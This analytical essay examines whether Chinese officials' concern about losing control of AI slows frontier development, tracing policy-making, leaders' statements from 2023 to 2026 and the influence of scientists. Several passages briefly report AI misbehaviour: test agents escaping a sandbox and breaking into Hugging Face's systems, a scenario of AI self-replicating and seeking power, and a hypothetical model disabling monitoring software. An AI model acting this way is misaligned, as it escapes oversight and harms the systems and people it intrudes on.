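# Does Chinese official concern about losing control of AI restrain frontier development?

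## How Beijing makes AI policy and what restraint would mean

China and the United States do more than any other countries to advance frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. Since 2023, China's leaders have also said, in growing detail, that AI must stay safe, controllable and under human control. Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party and the state, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", as NDTV's *Explained* reported. These aims can conflict. If the government took the danger of losing control seriously enough, it might make companies more cautious about training models, releasing them or spending money than they would otherwise be. Alternatively, it might issue warnings and press ahead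 regardless.

Such caution would affect only a handful of companies at the frontier. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in China, but few of them compete internationally. DeepSeek, a start-up tied to a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM, Alibaba makes Qwen, and ByteDance and Tencent train models of their own. Many of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify them.

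*China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, placed third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. It adds that Chinese models generally trail American ones. Some in the Chinese industry seem to agree. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has publicly wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American developers now debate.

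### Who decides

The Party sets the direction of policy, and the state turns it into plans and rules. Xi and the Politburo, the small group of leaders who direct the Party between meetings of its Central Committee, are at the top. They state their views on AI in speeches, in Politburo study sessions (where they hear an expert lecture and Xi sets out the Party's position) and in the decisions of Central Committee meetings, or plenums. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The plenum document most relevant to AI is the Third Plenum Decision of July 2024, a broad reform programme that included a call for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety.

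Several agencies then share the work under the State Council, China's cabinet. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, coordinates investment and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research funding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the main regulator of AI services. It answers to a Party commission and runs the filing system that generative AI services must pass through. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so the same official is in charge of AI rules and online censorship. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, writes technical detail under CAC guidance, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks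 and countermeasures. Local governments and companies carry out the policies set above them. Provinces also test policies before Beijing adopts them nationally. Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence by late 2024, and most of those policies aimed to promote development.

No single leader below Xi is in charge of AI policy. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the CAC and has a seat on the national security commission, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science policy, and other vice premiers handle finance and industry. A warning about AI risk and a proposal for a new data centre will therefore tend to reach the top through different officials.

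The same analysis finds that, as of June 2026, China lacked something more basic: an agency with both the skill to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and the authority to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which acts as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. Leaders who wanted to halt a particular training run would have had no dedicated body to identify which one. The Asia Society describes much the same problem in Washington, so the gap is only weak evidence that Beijing does not care.

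### How a slogan becomes a rule

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as a new technology or a public scandal. In the second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and what sort of problem. In the third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do, and in the fourth, ministries compete to write the regulation. Ideas often travel back up the funnel too.

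Deepfake regulation went through the whole process. Face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention, and between 2017 and 2020 the concern spread through the bureaucracy while regulators took stopgap measures and asked analysts for options (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Tencent managed to replace the word "deepfakes" with the more neutral "deep synthesis", the term used in the regulation's title. A Central Committee document called for measures in December 2020, the CAC published a draft rule in January 2022, and the binding final rule followed in November 2022, just under two years after the Party's instruction.

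Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC began work on another rule. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could meet. Scholars published objections, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The July 2023 version was much milder. The NDRC was listed second among its signatories, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, interpret this as a sign of the planners' growing influence. TC260 then wrote the technical requirements that told companies how to comply. Regulators still soften drafts. In 2026 they relaxed several requirements of a rule on AI companions before finalising it, though they tightened its protections for children, according to the newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

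Given this history, it seems less significant that Chinese leaders speak vaguely about AI safety. When Xi said in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", he gave policymakers a direction and left the details to them. Sheehan found little sign in 2023 that Xi was personally managing AI regulation, although he later saw the Politburo taking a closer interest. Slogans promoting growth are just as vague. Singer and Sheehan call the AI+ initiative, Beijing's campaign to spread AI through the economy, a "policy meme", and as of mid-2025 it assigned no ministry a specific task. Local governments still turned it into targets, and Liaoning province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

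Other announcements have gone years without being carried out. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, and the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft had appeared when it was written. A vague phrase from the top can lead to a serious campaign or to very little, so one has to look at what the lower levels did with it.

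It is also hard, so far, to judge Beijing's sincerity from the timing of its rules. If the Third Plenum's call of July 2024 had followed the same timetable as the deepfake rules, it would have led to binding rules by around the middle of 2026. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and by September drafting had begun on a mandatory safety standard for them, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported. That is roughly the normal pace. But the deepfake rules are only one precedent, and the generative AI rule took only eight months from the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that Beijing can move faster when it feels the need.

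Even a binding rule may not change what companies do. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that Chinese regulators tend to write extensive rules and enforce them selectively. They strictly enforce the rules on political content. Entrepreneurs he met in Shanghai in 2024 said officials constantly tested their models and revised the list of unacceptable answers from week to week.

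### Loss of control, and the two meanings of anquan

Loss of control (失控) means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A real but limited case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. China's official framework describes a more extreme scenario, in which a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, until it competes with humans for control. Chinese documents use the term for anything from an agent that oversteps its permissions to a system that nobody can ever switch off.

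The concern is also political. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. An official can fear both the loss of human control and the loss of Party control, and the two fears will often lead to the same precautions.

The word *anquan* (安全) can also confuse English readers because it means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to a factory accident, a hacked power grid, political stability, a chatbot's answers about Taiwan or the defence of the country. ChinAI's translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, keeps both words in its title. According to Ng, regulators focused on social stability and data security up to 2024, though an English reader may take the *anquan* self-assessment that the CAC requires of AI developers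 to mean tests for dangerous capabilities. A February 2024 TC260 document advised companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but it set no concrete tests for them.

Sheehan told Colville that before 2023 official talk of AI *anquan* mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content control, and that it then began to include catastrophic risk. He pointed to the Third Plenum Decision, which put the subject in a section on public safety. Ng notes that the Decision's official study materials, co-edited by Xi, list AI alongside biological security and natural disasters. But the older meanings persist. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a working group on AI safety standards and has asked it to anticipate frontier risks, but *AI Safety in China #26* records that one of his deputies comes from a research institute of the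 police ministry and another from the national computer emergency response centre.

How often officials say "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI, and so is a budget line for AI *anquan* that does not specify its purpose. That money could pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control or for better censorship filters. It is more useful to check which hazard a text names.

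### What would count as restraint

Restraint here means a decision on training, spending or release that is slower, smaller or more expensive than it would have been without worry about loss of control. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without that worry. The definition excludes political content filtering, which takes developers time and money but stems from a different worry, and safety rules that a company would have followed anyway. It includes small changes, so a laboratory that holds back a model for two weeks to test whether its agents stay inside a sandbox has shown restraint, even if the delay makes no difference to the industry.

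For official concern to slow Chinese AI, it would normally have to pass through four steps:

1. A leader or a Party document states the concern.
2. An agency turns it into a rule or a budget.
3. A company decides something differently as a result, for example by postponing a training run or keeping a model's weights private.
4. The pace of frontier development changes.

Official concern can fail to restrain frontier development at any step. A speech may produce no rule, and a rule may go unenforced or require only paperwork. If one company delays its model while three competitors release theirs on schedule, that company has shown restraint, but the country's progress has barely changed. Officials can also act on a single company without issuing a rule, as Zhejiang's provincial authorities reportedly did in 2025 when they began screening DeepSeek's potential investors. Officials may therefore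 be applying private pressure even where no rule has been published, though such pressure is much harder to document.

A laboratory in Hangzhou might plan to start training its next model in March but not start until September. The delay would be restraint if testers had found that the current model switches off monitoring software during long tasks, and managers wanted to fix this before building anything stronger. But the laboratory might instead have been unable to get enough chips. American export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy, and Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025 that a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying DeepSeek's R2 model. The laboratory might also have lacked money, as venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025.

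Officials may instead have stepped in for political reasons. A laboratory could lose months while officials vet its investors, or while it retrains a model that gave politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan. Officials can also hold up a release to keep technology in China. In July 2026 the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights, according to people quoted in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. By October, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, was analysing new export controls on AI.

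In every case, an outsider would see six quiet months and then a training run. The company's own explanation might not help. A firm that is short of chips has some reason to talk about careful testing instead, and a firm under official instructions may prefer to say nothing. The causes can also overlap. If the laboratory spent the spring on safety tests, but its chips were never going to arrive before September, the tests did not delay anything. They may have made the model safer, but they would not meet the definition of restraint. Chips that sat idle during the tests would be much better evidence, as would an internal record showing that managers moved the start date because of what the testers found.

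## What Chinese leaders have said about keeping AI under control, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials, in very general terms, to guard against the risks of AI. By July 2026 Xi Jinping was talking about measures to prevent loss of control. Party drafters choose their words with care and tend to repeat them for years, so a new phrase usually reflects a decision to add it. The exact Chinese matters too, because English translators use "control" for several different Chinese expressions. These are the main statements:

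| Date | Occasion | Chinese wording | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | 重视防范风险 | pay attention to guarding against risks |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum Decision | 人工智能安全监管制度 | AI safety supervision and regulation system |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable and controllable |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI is always under human control |
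| 17 July 2026 | Close of the same speech | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures to prevent loss of control |
| 30 July 2026 | Politburo meeting on the economy | 完善人工智能治理体系 | improve the AI governance system |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi's talks with Donald Trump | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | maintain human control over AI technologies |
| 16 October 2026 | State Council meeting | 守牢人工智能安全底线 | hold the bottom line on AI safety |

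### From guarding against risks to a supervision system

The April 2023 statement came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and was one sentence in the readout (the official summary) of a meeting on the economy. The leaders told officials to pay attention to developing general AI, to create an environment for innovation and to guard against risks, in that order, but did not specify which risks. Their term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, or just a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. Webster and Loke, in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments for Stanford's DigiChina project, describe the Politburo's message after ChatGPT as a call to balance development with governance. That seems fair, though it gives governance more weight than the original sentence did.

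Chinese leaders were soon more explicit in front of foreign audiences. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. China Media Project, a research group that studies Party language, traces the idea of an AI safety supervision system to that initiative. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI. The idea behind Xi's phrase at the White House in 2026 was not new.

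In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Human control" had a definite meaning here, which was that this decision could not be handed to a machine. The agreement did not limit how capable AI systems could become.

The Central Committee made the supervision system a domestic commitment in the Third Plenum Decision of July 2024, which called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" in the official English version. Concordia AI points out that the translators chose "safety", whereas the translators of some earlier documents chose "security". The sentence appears among public-safety matters, next to cybersecurity and natural disasters, which also suggests a concern with large-scale harm. In a separate clause, quoted by China Media Project, the committee called for better mechanisms to develop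 and manage generative AI.

The sentence on oversight gives officials little guidance. It specifies no hazard or responsible agency, and its only deadline is the 2029 one for the whole reform programme.

The Party study guide that accompanied the Decision is blunter. Its editors, who included Xi, told Party members not to sacrifice safety for development, and they urged "forward-looking prevention and constraint-based guidance", in Concordia AI's paraphrase. Of the leadership's texts in these years, this one comes closest to an argument for restraint, because it puts safety first when the two aims conflict. But it gives officials no way to measure whether a new model is too dangerous to train.

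At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car and said the world should learn from the UN's record on nuclear security and biosafety. He also called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely event with a large impact. Most Chinese statements deal with what AI systems might do or how people might misuse them, but this one treated the race itself as a danger. However, Ding was addressing an international audience about an international problem, and he did not offer to slow China's own development. His brake comparison could support slowing AI development, but it could also support adding safety measures so that development can continue quickly.

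### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks. Topics since 2022 have included border defence, new energy and reform of the World Trade Organization, according to the official list, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since October 2018.

An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that Party staff choose an expert for these study sessions and work with him until the lecture fits the leader's priorities. One professor said he prepared for more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. Xinhua, the state news agency, then summarises Xi's closing speech for the public. The sessions usually broadcast a position that Xi already holds, but some lead to action. For example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in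 its 2021 guidelines on blockchain.

*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the readout of a study session on AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its headline is about self-reliance, application and "orderly development". Only one of the six paragraphs reporting Xi's speech deals mainly with risk, and it accounts for about an eighth of the words. Elsewhere Xi asked officials to master high-end chips and basic software, build computing infrastructure, bring AI into industry, and support it through taxation, government procurement and education. In the paragraph on risk, he said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

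The readout also uses "controllable" in two senses, so counting the word would be a misleading way to measure concern about losing control of AI. In the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", it describes how AI behaves. In Xi's call for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software, it means free from problematic foreign dependence or interference, according to the editor's notes in Webster and Loke. A Chinese AI system that runs entirely on domestic chips could be controllable in the second sense even if its operators couldn't shut it down.

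Some of the language on risk was old, such as "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi had used at the 2018 session. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI identified three changes in the DigiChina collection. Chinese leaders had never called AI risks "unprecedented". They usually gave safety a sentence or two in such documents, but this time they gave it a paragraph. The call for monitoring, warning and emergency systems was new at this level, although officials had described similar mechanisms in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. Xi seems to have given his authority to ideas already circulating lower down.

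The specialists disagreed about what would follow. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the directives pointed to imminent regulation. Wagner and Zhou were less sure, since the standards agencies already had detailed work plans and might carry on with them. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expected officials to promote AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She argued that Beijing was unlikely to suppress it out of fear that it would be uncontrollable.

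Xi did not say which dangers he had in mind. Helen Toner of CSET noted in Webster and Loke that the readout had nothing on language models, AI agents, AGI or superintelligence, and she was struck by how little the message had changed when the technology had changed so much. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the leaders had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. Earlier in 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, CnAISDA had circulated a document that mentioned early-warning thresholds for AI systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk's contributor saw an echo of this in Xi's call for early warning. The wording is similar, but "early warning" is also a standard term in Chinese emergency management, so the similarity cannot establish that Xi was thinking of catastrophes of this kind.

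The choice of lecturer is equally hard to interpret. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner took this as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. ChinaTalk's contributor emphasised Zheng's warnings that AI is a double-edged sword and that technology has caused disasters for humanity in the past. Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, later co-wrote a paper on countering the security risks of AGI. The contributor's view is that Xi's advisers resemble Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, prominent researchers who warn about AI, more than Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such warnings.

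Neither argument is strong. Zheng has also set researchers the goal of giving machines self-awareness and emotions, which seems at odds with a preoccupation with control. Gao published his paper in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it cannot show what he told the Politburo. Neither Zheng's slides nor the discussion that followed his lecture is public.

Six months later, the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Much as Xi had at the study session, it asked first for a nationwide push to apply AI across the economy, and then for stronger governance through better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. In the chapter on national security, it listed AI, data, biology, nuclear technology and outer space among the emerging fields where China should build up its security capacity. This confirms that AI is on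 the security agenda, but "security capacity" could equally mean protecting AI systems from foreign hackers or keeping them under human control, and the committee did not specify which.

### "Always under human control"

Xi's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is the fullest statement by any Chinese leader on keeping AI under control. He makes four points in the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The first is about openness and innovation, and the second, about risk, includes human control. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", and that countries should deal with both its inherent risks and the secondary ones that follow from its use. He repeated the 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time with the stated purpose of keeping AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph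 he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but Beijing often makes this complaint about American technology controls.

Near the end, Xi went further and said that the faster AI advances, the more accurately its direction must be set, the more precisely governments must calibrate supervision, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The Chinese text, Xi (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, uses the word 失控 (loss of control), which is also the term for the hazard in China's technical documents. This is the clearest evidence that concern about loss of control specifically, and not just as one possible meaning of *anquan*, had reached the top of the Party.

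The sentence also indicates that Xi took rapid progress as given and wanted safety measures to keep up with it. Someone who wanted a slowdown would have asked developers to wait until those measures were ready. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", which fits this interpretation.

He was much more concrete about spreading AI than about controlling it. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He also said the core industries of China's smart economy were already worth more than 1 trillion yuan. He gave no number, date or institution for preventing loss of control. This is not very surprising in a diplomatic speech, where audiences expect aid pledges, but it means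 the warning contains nothing an outsider could check.

Less than two weeks later, on 30 July, the Politburo met to set economic policy for the rest of the year. According to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026), the leaders asked officials to press on with the AI Plus programme, develop new forms of the smart economy and improve the AI governance system. Governance came last, with no reference to human control. One would expect growth to dominate an economic meeting, but these instructions were for the people who run ministries and provinces, and they reduced Xi's warning to a general request for better governance.

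Xi raised the issue again at the White House arrival ceremony on 24 September, saying that China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control. He also put AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). A US official told the newspaper that this reflected growing concern inside China about whether either government could contain the technology. This is useful evidence, though it comes from an unnamed official of another government.

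Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), has a paragraph on AI between those on trade and Taiwan. Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together against misuse. He then said that humans must keep control of the technology, using the word 管控, which combines management with control and is broader than the 控制 of his Shanghai speech. The agency's English report, *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), translates it as "control". Officials could achieve 管控 through ordinary regulation, whereas an AI that resists being switched off is clearly a failure of 控制. Xi may not have intended any distinction, however, so it would be unwise to read much into the change.

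Before the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". The published accounts do not record Xi agreeing to this or asking for limits on development, so Trump may have been right at least that China was not seeking limits. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters about a planned US-China AI dialogue and an American proposal for the governments to notify each other, presumably about incidents or risks. Both measures would help the governments discuss a loss of control, but neither would require a company to postpone anything.

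### October 2026

The Party and the cabinet returned the warning to domestic policy on 9 October, in guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports that they again called for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". They also called for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and data, and full implementation of AI Plus. They threatened to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, but Reuters mentions no comparable penalty for officials who neglect AI safety.

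Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI again on 13 October, to a group of business executives and academics chaired by Tim Cook of Apple. According to Xinhua's summary, *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he stressed the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI. The summary has none of the vivid warnings from Davos, but it is only a few paragraphs long and he may have said more.

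Three days later, Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the progress of AI Plus. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, most of the meeting's conclusions on AI concerned practical uses, algorithms, data and electricity for computing. At the end, the ministers called for stronger risk assessment and for measures that differ by industry and level of risk. Such measures are more specific than a general call for safety, and could lead to strict rules for hospitals or power grids. But they apply to where people use AI, and would not clearly cover a company training a frontier model.

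On the same day, Xi visited a computing hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. UDN's *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設* reports that he told officials the computing industry was growing ever faster and had broad prospects, and that they must finish the remaining projects on schedule. He also asked for computing centres to be efficient, green and *anquan* (safe and secure), which here almost certainly refers to how the facilities are run. His instruction to finish on schedule does not contradict his July warning, since a government can build data centres and also supervise what companies do with them.

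The Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October, was about discipline within the Party. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the committee praises the Politburo's record on "both development and security" over the past year but does not single out AI there. A plenum on Party discipline was unlikely to produce new AI policy, so this is weak evidence about how concerned the leaders are.

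### More detail on control, but no call to slow down

Over three and a half years, the leadership became more specific about the danger and the tools for dealing with it. Leaders spoke first of unnamed "risks", then of "unprecedented" risks, and then of loss of control. They began with a general instruction to be careful, then called for a supervision system, and later for monitoring, warning and emergency response. It is hard to explain all of this as a performance for foreigners, because the Third Plenum Decision, its study guide, the 2025 readout and the October 2026 guidelines were all addressed to Chinese officials, and Xinhua published Xi's Shanghai speech in full in Chinese. However, Li Qiang and Ding made their sharpest remarks at Davos, and Xi has talked about human control mainly at international events.

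The texts changed little on other points. No leader has publicly identified a capability that should stop a training run, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers, or named an agency with the power to order a stop. The list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems appeared in April 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, each time as something for officials to put in place. The repetition may mean that the work was under way and needed continued support, or that drafters had begun inserting the list as a stock phrase whenever they mentioned AI.

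None of these statements contains a call to develop AI more slowly. The study guide comes closest, followed by Ding's warning about disorderly competition. The share of a text that deals with safety is a poor guide to its effect, since one sentence in a Central Committee document was enough to prompt the deepfake rules. Leaders can also give laboratories private orders that would not appear in a Xinhua summary. But most officials and company managers have to work from public texts. A provincial official could quote the study guide to justify delaying a data centre because of fears about AI, or quote Xi's remarks at Ulanqab to justify finishing it early.

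## The view that the concern is sincere and is becoming policy

Chinese leaders may have begun to talk about losing control of AI because scientists they trust persuaded them that the danger was real. Sheehan (2024) set out the evidence for this explanation in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. Around 2020, some of China's most prominent computer scientists began to voice concern about catastrophic risks. Several of them advise the government, and official language moved closer to theirs after ChatGPT was released. Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, has since written about the institutions that followed. Both also see a political motive in the Party's fear of losing its own control.

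Analysts at Concordia AI interpret the evidence similarly. In their newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*, they took the 2025 Politburo study session as a sign of heightened concern. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume.

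These writers argue that the concern about losing control of AI is real, that it has reached China's top leaders, and that binding rules may follow. They do not claim that Beijing has already slowed frontier development.

### The scientists who worry

Andrew Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and graduates of his elite programme at Tsinghua University have founded leading AI start-ups. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing a paper that warned of human extinction. The paper called for large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A laboratory that did so would have to spend less on making its models more capable, or raise far more money.

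Other senior figures have spoken publicly about the dangers. The table draws on profiles by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and on the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

| Person | Post | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Said in 2024: "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" |
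| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; adviser to the State Council | Signed joint statements with Western scientists on existential risks from AI |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Lab | Wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause; later preferred faster work on defences |
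| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of a Beijing AI safety institute | Warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; head of a Tsinghua security centre | Wants the major powers to work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry |

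At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, but Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, described AGI as a distant possibility. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) found a growing number of sceptics among elites in the media, universities and policy circles. Their concerns include hype, badly coordinated deployment and the effect on jobs, as well as safety. The calls for caution that officials hear are therefore only partly about loss of control.

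It seems unlikely that the scientists are feigning concern for a foreign audience. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences. The essay acknowledges that some experts may speak up partly to look farsighted. Zhang also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

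Their institutions' work is better evidence of sincerity than their statements. Zhou's laboratory produces much of China's best research on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

### How their advice reaches the leadership

Sheehan believes that academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, and that company executives have less. Chinese ministries appoint professors to advisory bodies and consult them when developing policy. Gao sits on several of these bodies.

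The history of one phrase suggests that this advice reaches China's top leaders. In September 2021 a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry, but Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023, and Xi repeated them in Shanghai in 2026.

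The experts on Xue's committee used the phrase two years before Xi did, as one would expect if they had influenced him, but Xi's drafters could easily have thought of it themselves.

Sheehan drew cautious conclusions from China's other moves in late 2023. That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit recognised the risks of frontier AI. The declaration placed no new requirements on signatories, and Beijing had reason to sign anyway because it had long worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Sheehan gave more weight to the Third Plenum Decision of 2024, but the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations and did not refer explicitly to frontier risks. A later article in the People's Daily did call for research on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", but Singer and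 colleagues identify its author as a senior official in Jiangsu province, so it is weaker evidence of what the central leadership meant.

Security officials have taken up the subject too. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for stronger risk assessment in an essay in the Party's theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in a passage on technological change. *AI Safety in China #20* finds a hint of concern about loss of control in his use of "safe, reliable and controllable", though the slogan is so old and broad that it is weak evidence of that concern. The same issue describes an essay in another Party journal in which Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar, called for adding existential risks from AI to the national security agenda.

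The political motive is plausible. Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders may worry more about dangers from Chinese models than from foreign ones, because most citizens cannot use the foreign ones. This gives the Party a reason to watch Chinese labs. But a Party worried about its authority might be satisfied with obedient companies and politically reliable chatbots. Neither guarantees that operators can control a powerful model.

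### A safety institute without its own laboratory

The founding of CnAISDA in February 2025 was the scientists' biggest institutional success. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted one too. After several of them welcomed the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that governments with institutes had formed an international network that at first left China out. This gave China a diplomatic incentive as well, since CnAISDA could help it gain a place in international discussions.

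Beijing avoided choosing among competing institutions by making CnAISDA a network. The founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues wonder whether its role is to represent industrial development and balance the safety-focused members.

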